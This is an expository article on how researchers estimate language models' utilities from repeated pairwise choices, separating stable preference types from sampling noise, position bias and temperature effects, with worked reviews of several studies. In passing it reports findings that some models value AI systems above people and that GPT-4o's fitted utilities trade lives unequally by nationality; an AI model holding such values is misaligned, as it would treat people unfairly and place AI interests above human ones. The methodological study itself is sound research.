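# Stable preference types and within-session noise in measuring the utilities of language models

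## Choices, utilities and respondents when the chooser is a language model

A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, will usually answer when asked which of two outcomes it would prefer. Researchers ask a model thousands of such questions and use the counts of its answers to calculate a number for each outcome, called its utility, so that outcomes with higher utilities are chosen more often. Psychologists and economists developed the method for people, and the arithmetic is almost the same for models, but the interpretation is harder to carry over. A model asked the same question many times often gives different answers, and that variation can mean quite different things.

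If a model chooses between A and B in 100 separate trials and picks A in 50 of them, it may be close to indifferent, so that each answer is roughly a coin toss. Or the trials may come from two preference types, which are unobserved groups that each have their own utilities. Half the trials would then come from a type that firmly prefers A and half from a type that firmly prefers B. The difference matters a good deal if A is "AIs gain the legal right to own property", because the model may be lukewarm about owning property or may strongly favour it in half its conversations.

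Some researchers measure these utilities to audit a model's values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two options at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, and reported cases in which a model valued AI systems above people. Others want to predict what a model will do when a user hands over a decision. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, review early work on AI agents that shop for their users, where a developer's design choices can lead an agent to buy something other than what its user would have bought. Still others use models as stand-ins for people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants, and found both less patient than humans about delayed rewards.

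Only auditing and prediction treat the utilities as the model's own. A simulation is meant to reproduce human utilities, so a split between types is desirable as long as the human population splits the same way.

### From choice frequencies to utilities

A task is one choice question, usually between two options, A and B. The respondent is the unit the analyst assumes has one set of preferences across several tasks. In an ordinary survey, that is a person. The choice probability is the share of times the respondent would pick A over B if the same task were repeated indefinitely under the same conditions.

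If choices never varied, utilities would only rank the options. Mazeika and colleagues give the textbook definition, in which the utility of x exceeds that of y exactly when the agent prefers x to y, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. When choices do vary, their frequencies also indicate how far apart the options are in utility, since an option chosen over another 95% of the time is presumably further ahead than one chosen 55% of the time.

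Random utility models build on this idea. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random term, and the respondent takes the option with the higher sum. The formula that results depends on the shape of the random terms. If they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probability takes the logit form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × [u(A) − u(B)]))

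Here u(A) and u(B) are the fixed utilities and s is the scale, which sets the size of utility differences relative to the noise. The background paper for the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics, which Daniel McFadden shared for this line of work, shows that the random terms shrink as s grows, and that in the limit the respondent always takes the better option. Choice data alone cannot separate s from the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving s leaves each probability unchanged. Analysts therefore usually set s to 1 and measure utility differences in units of noise.

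Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. They write π(A) for exp(s × u(A)), a positive number measuring A's strength, so the probability of choosing A over B becomes π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. One way to derive the model is to require that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This is a strong requirement for any chooser, and it means that a respondent's choices on some pairs determine the model's predictions for others.

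The main alternative gives each option a normally distributed utility, with its own mean μ and variance σ². It goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and Mazeika and colleagues use it for language models. When the two utilities are independent,

P(A over B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

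The two formulas give nearly the same probabilities. Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 1, with a logit scale of 1 and, for the normal version, a standard deviation of 1.2 on each option. The logit formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen and the normal formula gives 72%. With a gap of 2, both give 88%. With a gap of 3, they give 95% and 96%. Hamilton and colleagues likewise note that the two models usually fit data very similarly, so the choice between them seldom affects the conclusions. The number of sets of utilities the analyst allows matters much more.

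A respondent that picks A in 50 of 100 trials may be near indifference, with a utility gap of about zero. An equal mixture of two types, one favouring A and the other B, also picks A in 50% of trials if each type picks its favourite 98% of the time. In the logit formula, those types have gaps of about +3.9 and −3.9. An analyst who pools the trials and fits one gap will get zero, which is wrong for both types.

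The error shows up when utilities change. If A improves by half a unit of utility for everyone, the near-indifferent respondent goes from choosing A 50% of the time to 62%. The mixture goes from 50% to only 51%, because nobody in it was close to indifferent.

A second answer from the same respondent would also help. Two answers to the same task will agree half the time if every respondent is near indifference and the answers are independent, but about 96% of the time if the respondents belong to the two firm types. With only one answer per respondent, we cannot distinguish the two cases using this pair of options.

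### Types and noise in studies of people

Thurstone had already noticed this difficulty in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he distinguished a single observer who judges each pair many times (Case I) from a group of judges who each see every pair once (Case II). For the single observer, the normal curve was part of how Thurstone defined the psychological scale, so he didn't need to justify it. For a group, it was an assumption, which he thought safe for practical purposes, at least if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of what it was judging. The half-and-half example is such a split.

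McFadden treated an individual's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options, whereas psychologists had tended to regard the choice itself as random. In his basic set-up, as the Nobel Prize paper describes it, the analyst draws a person at random, records one choice, and moves on to the next person. The random term includes all differences in taste between people, along with any wavering by the same person from one day to the next.

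This did little harm for McFadden's purposes, because he wanted to know what share of a population would choose each option. In Access Magazine he recalled forecasting the use of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. His team's survey and models predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, against an official forecast of about 15%, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since his team had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would keep using buses. A forecast of the total can be accurate even when the assumptions about individuals are wrong, which is tolerable when planning a railway but much less so when trying to establish what a particular chooser values.

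Separating preference types from noise requires several choices from the same person. Latent classes, the statistical name for preference types, entered choice modelling in marketing, where shops had records of repeated purchases by the same customers. Kamakura and Russell (1989), in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, used scanner records of purchases to divide a market into segments that differed in brand preference and sensitivity to price. DeSarbo, Ramaswamy and Cohen (1995), in *Market Segmentation with Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, adapted the approach to surveys. They interviewed 600 shoppers in malls and asked each to choose from sixteen sets of eight products with prices. Sixteen choices were too few to estimate a separate set of utilities for every shopper, but enough to estimate utilities for a handful of types, the size of each type,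 and the probability that a given shopper belonged to it.

DeSarbo and colleagues settled on four types, which differed in ways that a pooled estimate could not show, however precise. When all shoppers were pooled, a new diet product had a utility 2.13 above that of a local brand. Under the logit formula, assuming equal prices, that gap implies an 89% chance of choosing the new product. Among the four types, the gap was 3.79, 3.47, 1.73 and −0.94. The type with the negative gap made up 6.8% of the sample and was very sensitive to price. By the same calculation, it would choose the new product only 28% of the time.

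The types are still a simplification. Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) point out that real differences in taste surely do not fall into discrete groups, and that a latent class model misses any variation within a class. Four types of shopper may usefully summarize 600 people who all differ a little. The same caution applies to any types found in a language model.

### What counts as the respondent

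In a shopping mall survey the respondent is clearly the shopper, but with a language model at least four things could count as the respondent, and "stable" means something different for each.

The most obvious respondent is the trained model itself, a fixed set of numerical weights produced by training. Its preferences would be stable if the same utilities held across conversations, wordings and instructions while the weights stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues work at roughly this level. They sample answers independently, present each pair in both orders, and pool the results into one set of utilities per model. This treats the model as a single respondent completing many tasks, and any difference between conversations as noise. An option that the model strongly favours in half the conversations and strongly rejects in the other half would tend to get a middling mean and a large variance,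 much like an option on which it wavers in every conversation.

Stability at this level also ends with the next update, even if the model keeps its name. Reusens and colleagues cite work by Allouah and others in which model updates substantially changed the market shares of the products that shopping agents chose.

A persona is a character or point of view that a prompt gives the model, or that the model adopts unasked. A natural test of a persona's stability is whether it has the same utilities in a new conversation and after the prompt is reworded. A model could fail the test for the trained model and pass this one if its choices depended heavily on the persona but were consistent within each. The studies that Reusens and colleagues review give some reason to doubt that models would pass, because models do not always follow an assigned persona consistently, especially when its preferences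 are uncommon, and may fall back on stereotypes.

A session is one conversation in which the model answers several tasks and can read its earlier answers. It most closely resembles a person filling in a questionnaire, and it supplies the repeated choices that latent class models need. Stability would mean that the same utilities underlie the first and last answers. But the model produces each answer from text that includes its earlier ones. A model that chose A by chance at the start may go on choosing A to stay consistent, and by the tenth task the session will look like a firm type. This effect of earlier answers on later ones is called state dependence, and it would also produce the high agreement between repeated answers that earlier seemed to be the mark of a type. People who fill in questionnaires may do the same, but with a model the researcher can remove the earlier answers.

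The remaining option is the fresh call, a single task in a new conversation with no memory of any other. Goli and Singh used fresh calls throughout their study. Before every question, they reset the conversation to the same two opening messages, an instruction to act as a survey participant and a reply, written by them, in which the model agreed to take part. The reset kept each answer from influencing the next, but it also removed any record of which answers belonged together, beyond the model and prompt they shared. A preference within one call cannot be stable or unstable, because the call gives only one answer and there is nothing to compare it with. Researchers can test whether the proportion of A answers holds steady over many fresh calls, but that tests the stability of the trained model or the persona. Even if half of those calls came from a type that firmly prefers A, each would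 end after one answer, too soon to show that the preference was firm.

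## Where the variation in a model's answers comes from

Suppose we ask a model, in a fresh call, to choose between two investment portfolios and reply with only "A" or "B". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The same weights and prompt give the same scores every time. A program called the sampler then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and this draw is the only step that involves chance.

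The sampler first divides every score by the temperature T, a setting that the user or the provider picks. It then applies the softmax function, which makes the results positive and scales them to sum to one:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/T)

Here u(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the token "A" has a score of 21, "B" has 20, and all other tokens score far lower. At a temperature of 1, the model answers A 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effect of the gap and raises this to 88%, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100%. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where it controls the randomness of a system in the same formula, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes.

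### Softmax sampling as a random utility model

The odds of A against B depend only on the gap between their scores, exactly as in the logit formula for human choices, with 1/T in place of the scale s. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that sampling from the softmax is equivalent to picking the token with the highest total U(i) = u(i) + T × ε(i), where the ε terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. Both procedures pick token i with the same probability.

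The proof takes a few lines. A standard Gumbel variable falls below a value z with probability exp(−exp(−z)). Hold token i's own random term at e. Token i beats token j if ε(j) is less than e + (u(i) − u(j))/T, and because the terms are independent, the probability of beating every other token is the product of the separate probabilities. Multiplying that product by the Gumbel density at e, which is exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e)), gives

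exp(−e) × exp(−K × exp(−e)), where K = Σⱼ exp((u(j) − u(i))/T)

The overall probability is the integral over all values of e. Substituting t = exp(−e) turns this into the integral of exp(−Kt) over t from zero to infinity, which equals 1/K, the softmax probability of token i.

Machine-learning researchers already knew this result as the Gumbel-max trick. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) has a similar proof, which assumes that no token has a probability of exactly zero. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) illustrates how larger noise spreads the samples more evenly. Buchanan and Foster (2026) contribute the economic reading, in which the scores are utilities and the temperature is the size of the random term. They call the equivalence "not a metaphor" in their conference slides, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*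 On this reading, two batches of calls at different temperatures would look like classes that differ only in scale.

The formula doesn't specify how long the random terms last. McFadden's included differences in taste, which persist from one choice to the next, whereas a sampler draws new terms for every token. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) compares ordinary sampling with a method that draws one set of random terms and keeps it for all inputs. The two methods can give the same probabilities for a single token. Over many tasks, though, the fixed terms would act like a preference type, because a model that drew a high term for "A" would favor "A" on every task.

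Sampling a single token cannot produce distinct preference types. If two fresh calls use the same weights and prompt and ask for one token, they differ only in the sampler's noise, so a 50% share of A answers means that each call had a 50% chance of answering A. Types can arise only from something else that varies between calls, such as the prompt or text the model writes before answering.

The equivalence is limited evidence about preferences, because the formula can also fit outcomes that involve no preferences. If a chooser picks three options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, setting each option's utility to the logarithm of its probability and T to 1 makes the formula return exactly those probabilities. The same method would assign utilities to the faces of a loaded die. The claim can be tested only when the same utilities have to explain several prompts, so that choices on some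 pairs constrain the rest. The 170 portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's study form 14,365 pairs, but their utilities have only 169 free differences.

The model also assigns its scores to the tokens "A" and "B" rather than to the portfolios. If it scores "A" higher because "A" comes first, the formula counts the increase as utility. Buchanan and Foster accept that fixed utilities don't follow from the way a model generates text, so they test for them.

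### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster described each portfolio by its expected return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, from 10% to 55%. Seven of the twelve models had public weights, so the researchers could read the scores for "A" and "B" directly. The other five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for most of these the researchers had to estimate the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times. All twelve models answered in fresh calls, at temperature 1 and without reasoning first. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so they could cancel out any constant bonus for the first position.

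They scored the models on six tests, each with an index from 0 to 1.

| Test | What fixed, sensible utilities require | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As a portfolio improves from worse to better than another, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
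| Transitivity | A model that favours a over b and b over c also favours a over c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios have equal probabilities | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well on monotonicity, continuity and transitivity. These tests consider only which option is preferred, and Buchanan and Foster applied them after removing the position bonus. Most models failed on reflexivity, which measures the position bonus itself. GPT-4o scored 0.009, meaning it gave over 99% of the probability to one of two labels for the same portfolio. Scores on independence were also poor, so the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not. A random utility model with fixed utilities requires both to be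 stable.

The independence scores are hard to compare between models because they depend on how strongly each model responds to the options. For a single menu, Gemma 4's score of 0.122 would mean that the third portfolio changed the odds by a factor of about 15. The smaller Llama 3.1 model scored 0.920, equivalent to a factor of about 1.2, but it looks far more stable because it responds weakly to everything. An extra percentage point of return, with no added penalty for risk, moves Gemma 4's score gap by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.04. Converted into returns, the third portfolio's effect is equivalent to very roughly 2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4 for Llama.

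Buchanan and Foster then reduced each model's preferences to one risk parameter, β, in the utility function

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. All twelve estimates were positive, from 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. The difference is large enough to matter. Offered a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%, the larger Qwen 3 model would take the riskier portfolio 77% of the time and Ministral 3 would take it 31% of the time, according to the fitted utilities.

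Buchanan and Foster use only one parameter, β, per model. In their slides, they argue that a model can answer a large set of menus, which reduces the need for methods that let preferences vary across a population. That is reasonable for one-token answers to a fixed prompt, where a model can't have several preference types, but β might still change with the prompt. Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings on the seven open-weight models. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The smaller Llama 3.1's β was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a lightly reworded version, and 0.0002, which is close to no risk aversion, when the prompt set out the same numbers in a compact format.

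The utility function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps on menus selected to make the estimates precise, and 48% to 71% on randomly selected menus. Because the researchers read these scores directly, the unexplained variation is systematic behaviour that this utility function misses, not sampling noise. An analyst who saw only sampled answers could easily mistake it for noise.

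The method can at least recover a utility function when a model has one. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama 3.1 model towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and on new menus they estimated 0.00009 and 0.0046.

### Reasoning as a second draw

A model that reasons before answering adds another source of variation. The sampler first draws a reasoning text, one token at a time, and then draws an answer given that text. The probability of answering A is a sum over all the texts the model might write:

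P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(A given r)

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* defines an answer's probability with the same sum. The sum is a mixture model in which each reasoning text r is a component with weight P(r). Suppose 60% of the texts conclude that A is better, 40% conclude that B is, and the final answer nearly always follows the conclusion. The model will answer A in about 60% of calls, although in each call the answer is almost certain by the time the reasoning ends. Each text acts like a preference type that the sampler draws for one call and redraws for the next fresh call.

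When a model reasons before answering, temperature is no longer a simple measure of scale. If a one-token answer is A with probability 60% at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature raises that to 69%. With reasoning, halving the temperature of only the final draw would change very little, because the answer is already nearly certain by then. Lowering the temperature throughout would mainly change which texts the model writes, by favouring the likeliest token at each step, and those texts need not conclude in favour of A.

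Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open-weight models in their study to reason before choosing. The scale rose in all four, slightly in one and more than fourfold in the smaller Llama 3.1, so choices became more consistent. But the position bonus also grew in three and changed direction in the fourth. The smaller Llama's bonus rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which would raise its chance of choosing the first-listed of two equally good portfolios from 54% to 93%.

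### When option order passes for randomness

A model that always takes the first-listed option will choose A in exactly 50% of trials if A comes first in half of them. An indifferent model will also choose A in about 50% of trials. To tell them apart, let p₁ be the probability of choosing A when it comes first, p₂ the probability when it comes second, and p the average of the two. The variance of a choice between two options is p(1 − p), and it splits exactly into two parts:

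p(1 − p) = ½[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] + ¼(p₁ − p₂)²

The first part is variation within each order and the second is variation between orders. Both models have a total variance of 0.25, all of it within orders for the indifferent model and all of it between orders for the always-first model. Mazeika and colleagues pool the two orders into one count, which loses this distinction.

The order in which options are listed can produce what looks like a stable preference type as easily as what looks like noise. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If a researcher listed the safer portfolio first throughout some sessions and second throughout others, the model's answers would seem to come from two stable types, one cautious and one adventurous.

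Position matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the open-weight models they tested picked the same position after the options were swapped. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and 42% of pairs with about equal estimated utility. In the main text, they describe position bias as having no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios, which is hard to reconcile with the 14% reported in their appendix.

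The experimenter can also introduce randomness in other ways. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) re-examines a procedure meant to reveal what a model believes about coins before seeing any evidence. The researcher tells the model how many of 10 tosses came up heads and asks for a prediction for 100 tosses, then simulates 10 new tosses using the predicted share as the probability of heads, and repeats. After many rounds the predictions tend to pile up at 0% and 100%. A model that believed coins are always completely biased could produce this result, but so would one that multiplied by ten every time, because the number of simulated heads changes at random until it reaches 0 or 10 and then stays there.

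Cui and Yu vary the starting number to distinguish a sampled belief from a simple multiplier. A sampled belief should lead to the same distribution from any starting point, while for the simple multiplier, the share of runs ending at 100% should equal the starting share of heads. GPT-4o mini followed the multiplier's pattern at a temperature of 1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models, the final distribution did not depend on the starting number. When the question was about life expectancy, this was true of every model, including GPT-4o mini, so a model can be nearly deterministic on one kind of question and variable on another.

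### Matching pennies

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested order effects in a game where players have good reason to be unpredictable. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top and Left, or Bottom and Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. Whoever succeeds earns 2u dollars and the other earns u, except that Row earns ku for matching on Top and Left.

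In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Row must play Top half the time, because Column earns the same from Left and Right only at that mix. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects u + q(k − 1)u from Top and 2u − qu from Bottom. These are equal when q is 1/k. Raising Row's prize therefore changes how often Column should play Left, but Row should still play Top half the time.

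Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 and u to $10, $100 and $1,000, with no real payments. Three of the models were open-weight (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three were proprietary (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each prompt used letters to label the actions and had 12 versions, which combined three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning them to the actions and two listing orders. Each decision came from a fresh call, with 40 replies per version from the open-weight models and 10 from the proprietary ones.

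When k is 2, swapping the names of both players' actions leaves the game unchanged. With balanced versions, the pooled share of Top must therefore be about one half, however a model chooses. The table below shows the open-weight models' choices as Row when they answered without reasoning and u was $100. The variance shares are calculated from Foster's figures for the 12 versions.

| Model | Top, all versions | Top when listed first | Top when listed second | Variance between orders | Variance between all 12 versions |
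|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 49% | 86% | 12% | 55% | 56% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 52% | 56% | 47% | 1% | 12% |

The three models had nearly identical pooled shares but chose in different ways. Gemma 4 always followed the listing order. Qwen3.8's choices depended heavily on the order but also varied when the order stayed the same. Nemotron's choices were mostly noise, apart from a tendency to favour the letter Z and avoid W. Some of its 12% is sampling error, because there were only 40 replies per version.

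Foster also reports how often two replies to the same version agree. This is another measure of the variance within versions, because the expected rate of agreement is one minus twice that variance. Across the three base prizes, two of Qwen3.8's replies to the same version agreed 77% of the time in this condition. These replies were independent and shared only a prompt, so a high rate of agreement between repeated answers is not necessarily evidence of stable types, though it seemed to be earlier.

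Reasoning made the order effect at k = 2 almost total. As Row, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 of 1,440 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432 of 1,440. The proprietary models did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

A larger prize outweighed the effect of listing order on Row's choices, but it did not bring them to equilibrium. At k = 8, all six models with reasoning chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row, against an equilibrium share of 50%. People chose Top 96% of the time in the 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt from which Foster took the game. As Column, Nemotron took the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies. It chose Left in 47% of replies at both k = 4 and k = 8, but this near-even split again came from balancing the order of the actions rather than from indifference.

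Gemma 4 and Haiku came closer to real mixing as Column. At k = 4 they chose Left in 16% and 19% of replies, against an equilibrium share of 25%, and the share varied little between versions. Foster read 30 of their replies as Column, half of which chose Left and half Right. The replies that chose Right all cited the larger weight that equilibrium gives to Right, while those that chose Left all broke the tie by comparing the two players' combined earnings. This looks like a mixture over reasoning texts, where sampling produces one of two arguments and that argument determines the answer. The evidence is only suggestive, because Foster devised the categories after reading the replies and could see just a summary of Haiku's reasoning.

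Temperature mainly affected the variation within versions. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 gave its less common answer to a version 1.5% of the time on average at a temperature of 0.25, and 6.9% at 1.5. Overall, it chose the first-listed option 79% of the time at the lower temperature and 78% at the higher one. Qwen3.8 gave its less common answer 9% of the time at 0.25 and 31% at 1.25, while its share of first-listed choices fell from 65% to 57%. More random sampling can weaken an order effect, but pooled shares near one half would change little.

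### Choosing with stated probabilities

Foster's second task removed the opponent and the prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. The stated probability took nine values from 1/100 to 99/100. To follow this instruction in a single token, a model would need a score gap between the two letters equal to the logarithm of the stated odds, which is −0.69 for a probability of one third.

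None of the models reliably chose a letter with the probability stated in the instruction. When told to choose a letter with probability one half and to answer immediately, Qwen3.8 chose it 67% of the time, Gemma 4 75% and Nemotron 81%. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, across six temperatures. Nemotron instead chose the letter named in the instruction 56% of the time even when that letter's stated probability was 1/100.

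Reasoning made the models more deterministic. With unequal probabilities, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. At a probability of one half, Gemini chose the named letter 35% of the time when it came first and 67% when it came second. Its overall share was close to one half, at 51%, only because these two shares averaged out.

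Foster also had the models make ten decisions in a row with a record of their earlier choices in the prompt. At a stated probability of one half, five of the six models then chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, a split that ten independent coin tosses would produce only about a quarter of the time. Without the record, Gemma 4 had chosen the named letter 74% of the time, so this state dependence hid a preference rather than creating one.

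The models matched the stated probabilities much more closely when they had an external source of randomness. Foster gave them a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and they used it in nearly every decision, usually choosing the named letter if the number fell below its stated probability. The average error across the nine probabilities fell from 16–19 percentage points to 2.1–3.0 for the proprietary models and 0.9–1.4 for the open-weight ones, about what perfect implementation would produce with so few replies. The models could evidently follow the instruction once they had a random number, so the variation that sampling adds to their answers is a poor sign of deliberate randomization.

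In matching pennies, the tool was optional and the prompt gave no target probabilities. Haiku used the tool in 2,139 of 2,160 decisions, and the rate at which it chose Top as Row at k = 8 fell from 95% to 55%. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where the payoffs gave it no reason to favour either action, but in only 7% at the higher values of k, and it still chose Top 99% of the time at k = 8.

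## Fitting one utility function, and testing whether one is enough

Mazeika and colleagues treat all of this variation as noise around a single set of utilities. That may be reasonable, but their fit can't show that it is, because it can't represent a second preference type. Mathematical psychologists have older tests for this, based on how the choice probabilities of three pairs relate to one another.

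### From answers to utilities

The 500 outcomes in the study range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt labels two outcomes A and B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only the letter. The model answers each question 20 times, usually at a temperature of 1, with each outcome listed first ten times. An outcome's observed choice probability is the share of the 20 answers that favour it.

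Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead use 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, and choose them as they go. They start with a random set in which every outcome appears in two pairs, and fit provisional utilities. They then look for untested pairs whose outcomes have similar provisional means and few comparisons so far, ask the model about up to 500 of these, and fit again. A pair like the kayak and the asteroid would teach them little, because the answer is easy to predict.

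The fit uses Thurstone's formula, with a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 parameters in total. A program adjusts these until the predicted probabilities are close to the observed ones. Two of the parameters are redundant because the zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary.

Finally, the researchers test the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs that they kept out of the fit. A prediction is correct if the language model more often chose the outcome with a predicted probability above 50%. They call the share of correct predictions the utility model accuracy. This accuracy tests only the ranking of the means, because Thurstone's formula gives A a probability above 50% whenever A's mean is higher than B's, however large the variances are.

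### Coherence and model size

The accuracy was 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Across the models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as coherence emerging with scale, although they plot accuracy against MMLU scores rather than the number of parameters. All of their models date from 2024 or earlier.

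Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples. Deciding each pair by a single coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

Two other results support the same conclusion. In models with higher exam scores, the utility of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest Llama model tested, but on larger models they were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fit. This is some evidence that the larger models represent how good an outcome is before they compare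 it with another. But the researchers trained the probes on the same pooled answers, so the probes could not have identified separate types either.

A small model can have a utility function and still get a low accuracy. Suppose a model's utilities are fixed, but it picks the better of two outcomes only 55% of the time. In 20 answers, the better outcome will get a majority 59% of the time, a tie 16% and a minority 25%, so even the true utilities would score badly on such pairs. Some of the rise in accuracy with exam scores may therefore come from less noise rather than better-ordered preferences.

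High accuracy is also weaker evidence for a single set of utilities than it seems. If 70% of a model's calls came from a type that ranked all 500 outcomes in one order, and the other 30% from a type that ranked them in the reverse order, every pair would split 70–30 in favour of the larger type's choice. The majority preferences would contain no cycles, and one ranking would predict nearly all of them, even though the second type disagreed on every pair.

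GPT-4o can't be that divided. Its average confidence, the average share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, was 90.3%. (The random chooser's was 58.7%, about what 20 fair coin tosses give, because they rarely split exactly ten and ten.) The less popular outcome therefore got 9.7% of GPT-4o's answers on average. If a second type made up half the calls, it could firmly disagree with the first on at most about 19% of the pairs. If it made up 30%, the limit would be about 32%. Most of GPT-4o's preferences would be unaffected, but the disagreements could still include the outcomes that matter most to an auditor.

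### What the fit counts as noise

Because the fit has only one mean per outcome, disagreement between calls can appear only in the variances, and this can change what a published number means. Mazeika and colleagues use the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, and report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A model that used this rate in every call would be about evenly split between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person. So would a model that valued the lives equally in half its calls and traded them at a hundred to one in the other half, because it would choose the ten Americans in the first half and the one Japanese person in the second. Its pooled exchange rate would be ten to one, though it never used that rate in any call. The exchange rate alone can't show whether this happened with GPT-4o, but the data behind it might.

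The variances also absorb the effects of listing order. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to use order effects to express indifference when a prompt forces a choice. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and this improved accuracy on held-out pairs across many models. However, a constant bonus for the letter A would also produce GPT-4o's answers, because it would decide only the pairs that were already close.

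*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits the same kind of model to between 136 and 168 outcomes in each of several domains, and counts every reply that isn't a clear choice as half a vote for each option. The fit therefore can't distinguish a language model that refuses to compare two outcomes from one that is indifferent between them. To check the fit, the paper compares the fitted utilities with the number of people or animals saved, and finds an average rank correlation of 0.9998. This is good evidence that the fit works, but almost any preference type would favor saving more over saving fewer, so the check can't reveal a disagreement between types.

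The temperature checks also don't settle whether one utility function is enough. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted means at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, although fitted utilities shift with some other changes of context. These correlations don't include the variances, where a second preference type would be most likely to show up.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

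To test whether one utility function is enough, we need to look at the probabilities themselves and not only at which option is ahead. The usual conditions concern three options. Suppose a respondent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Then:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that P(A over C) is at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that P(A over C) is at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C).

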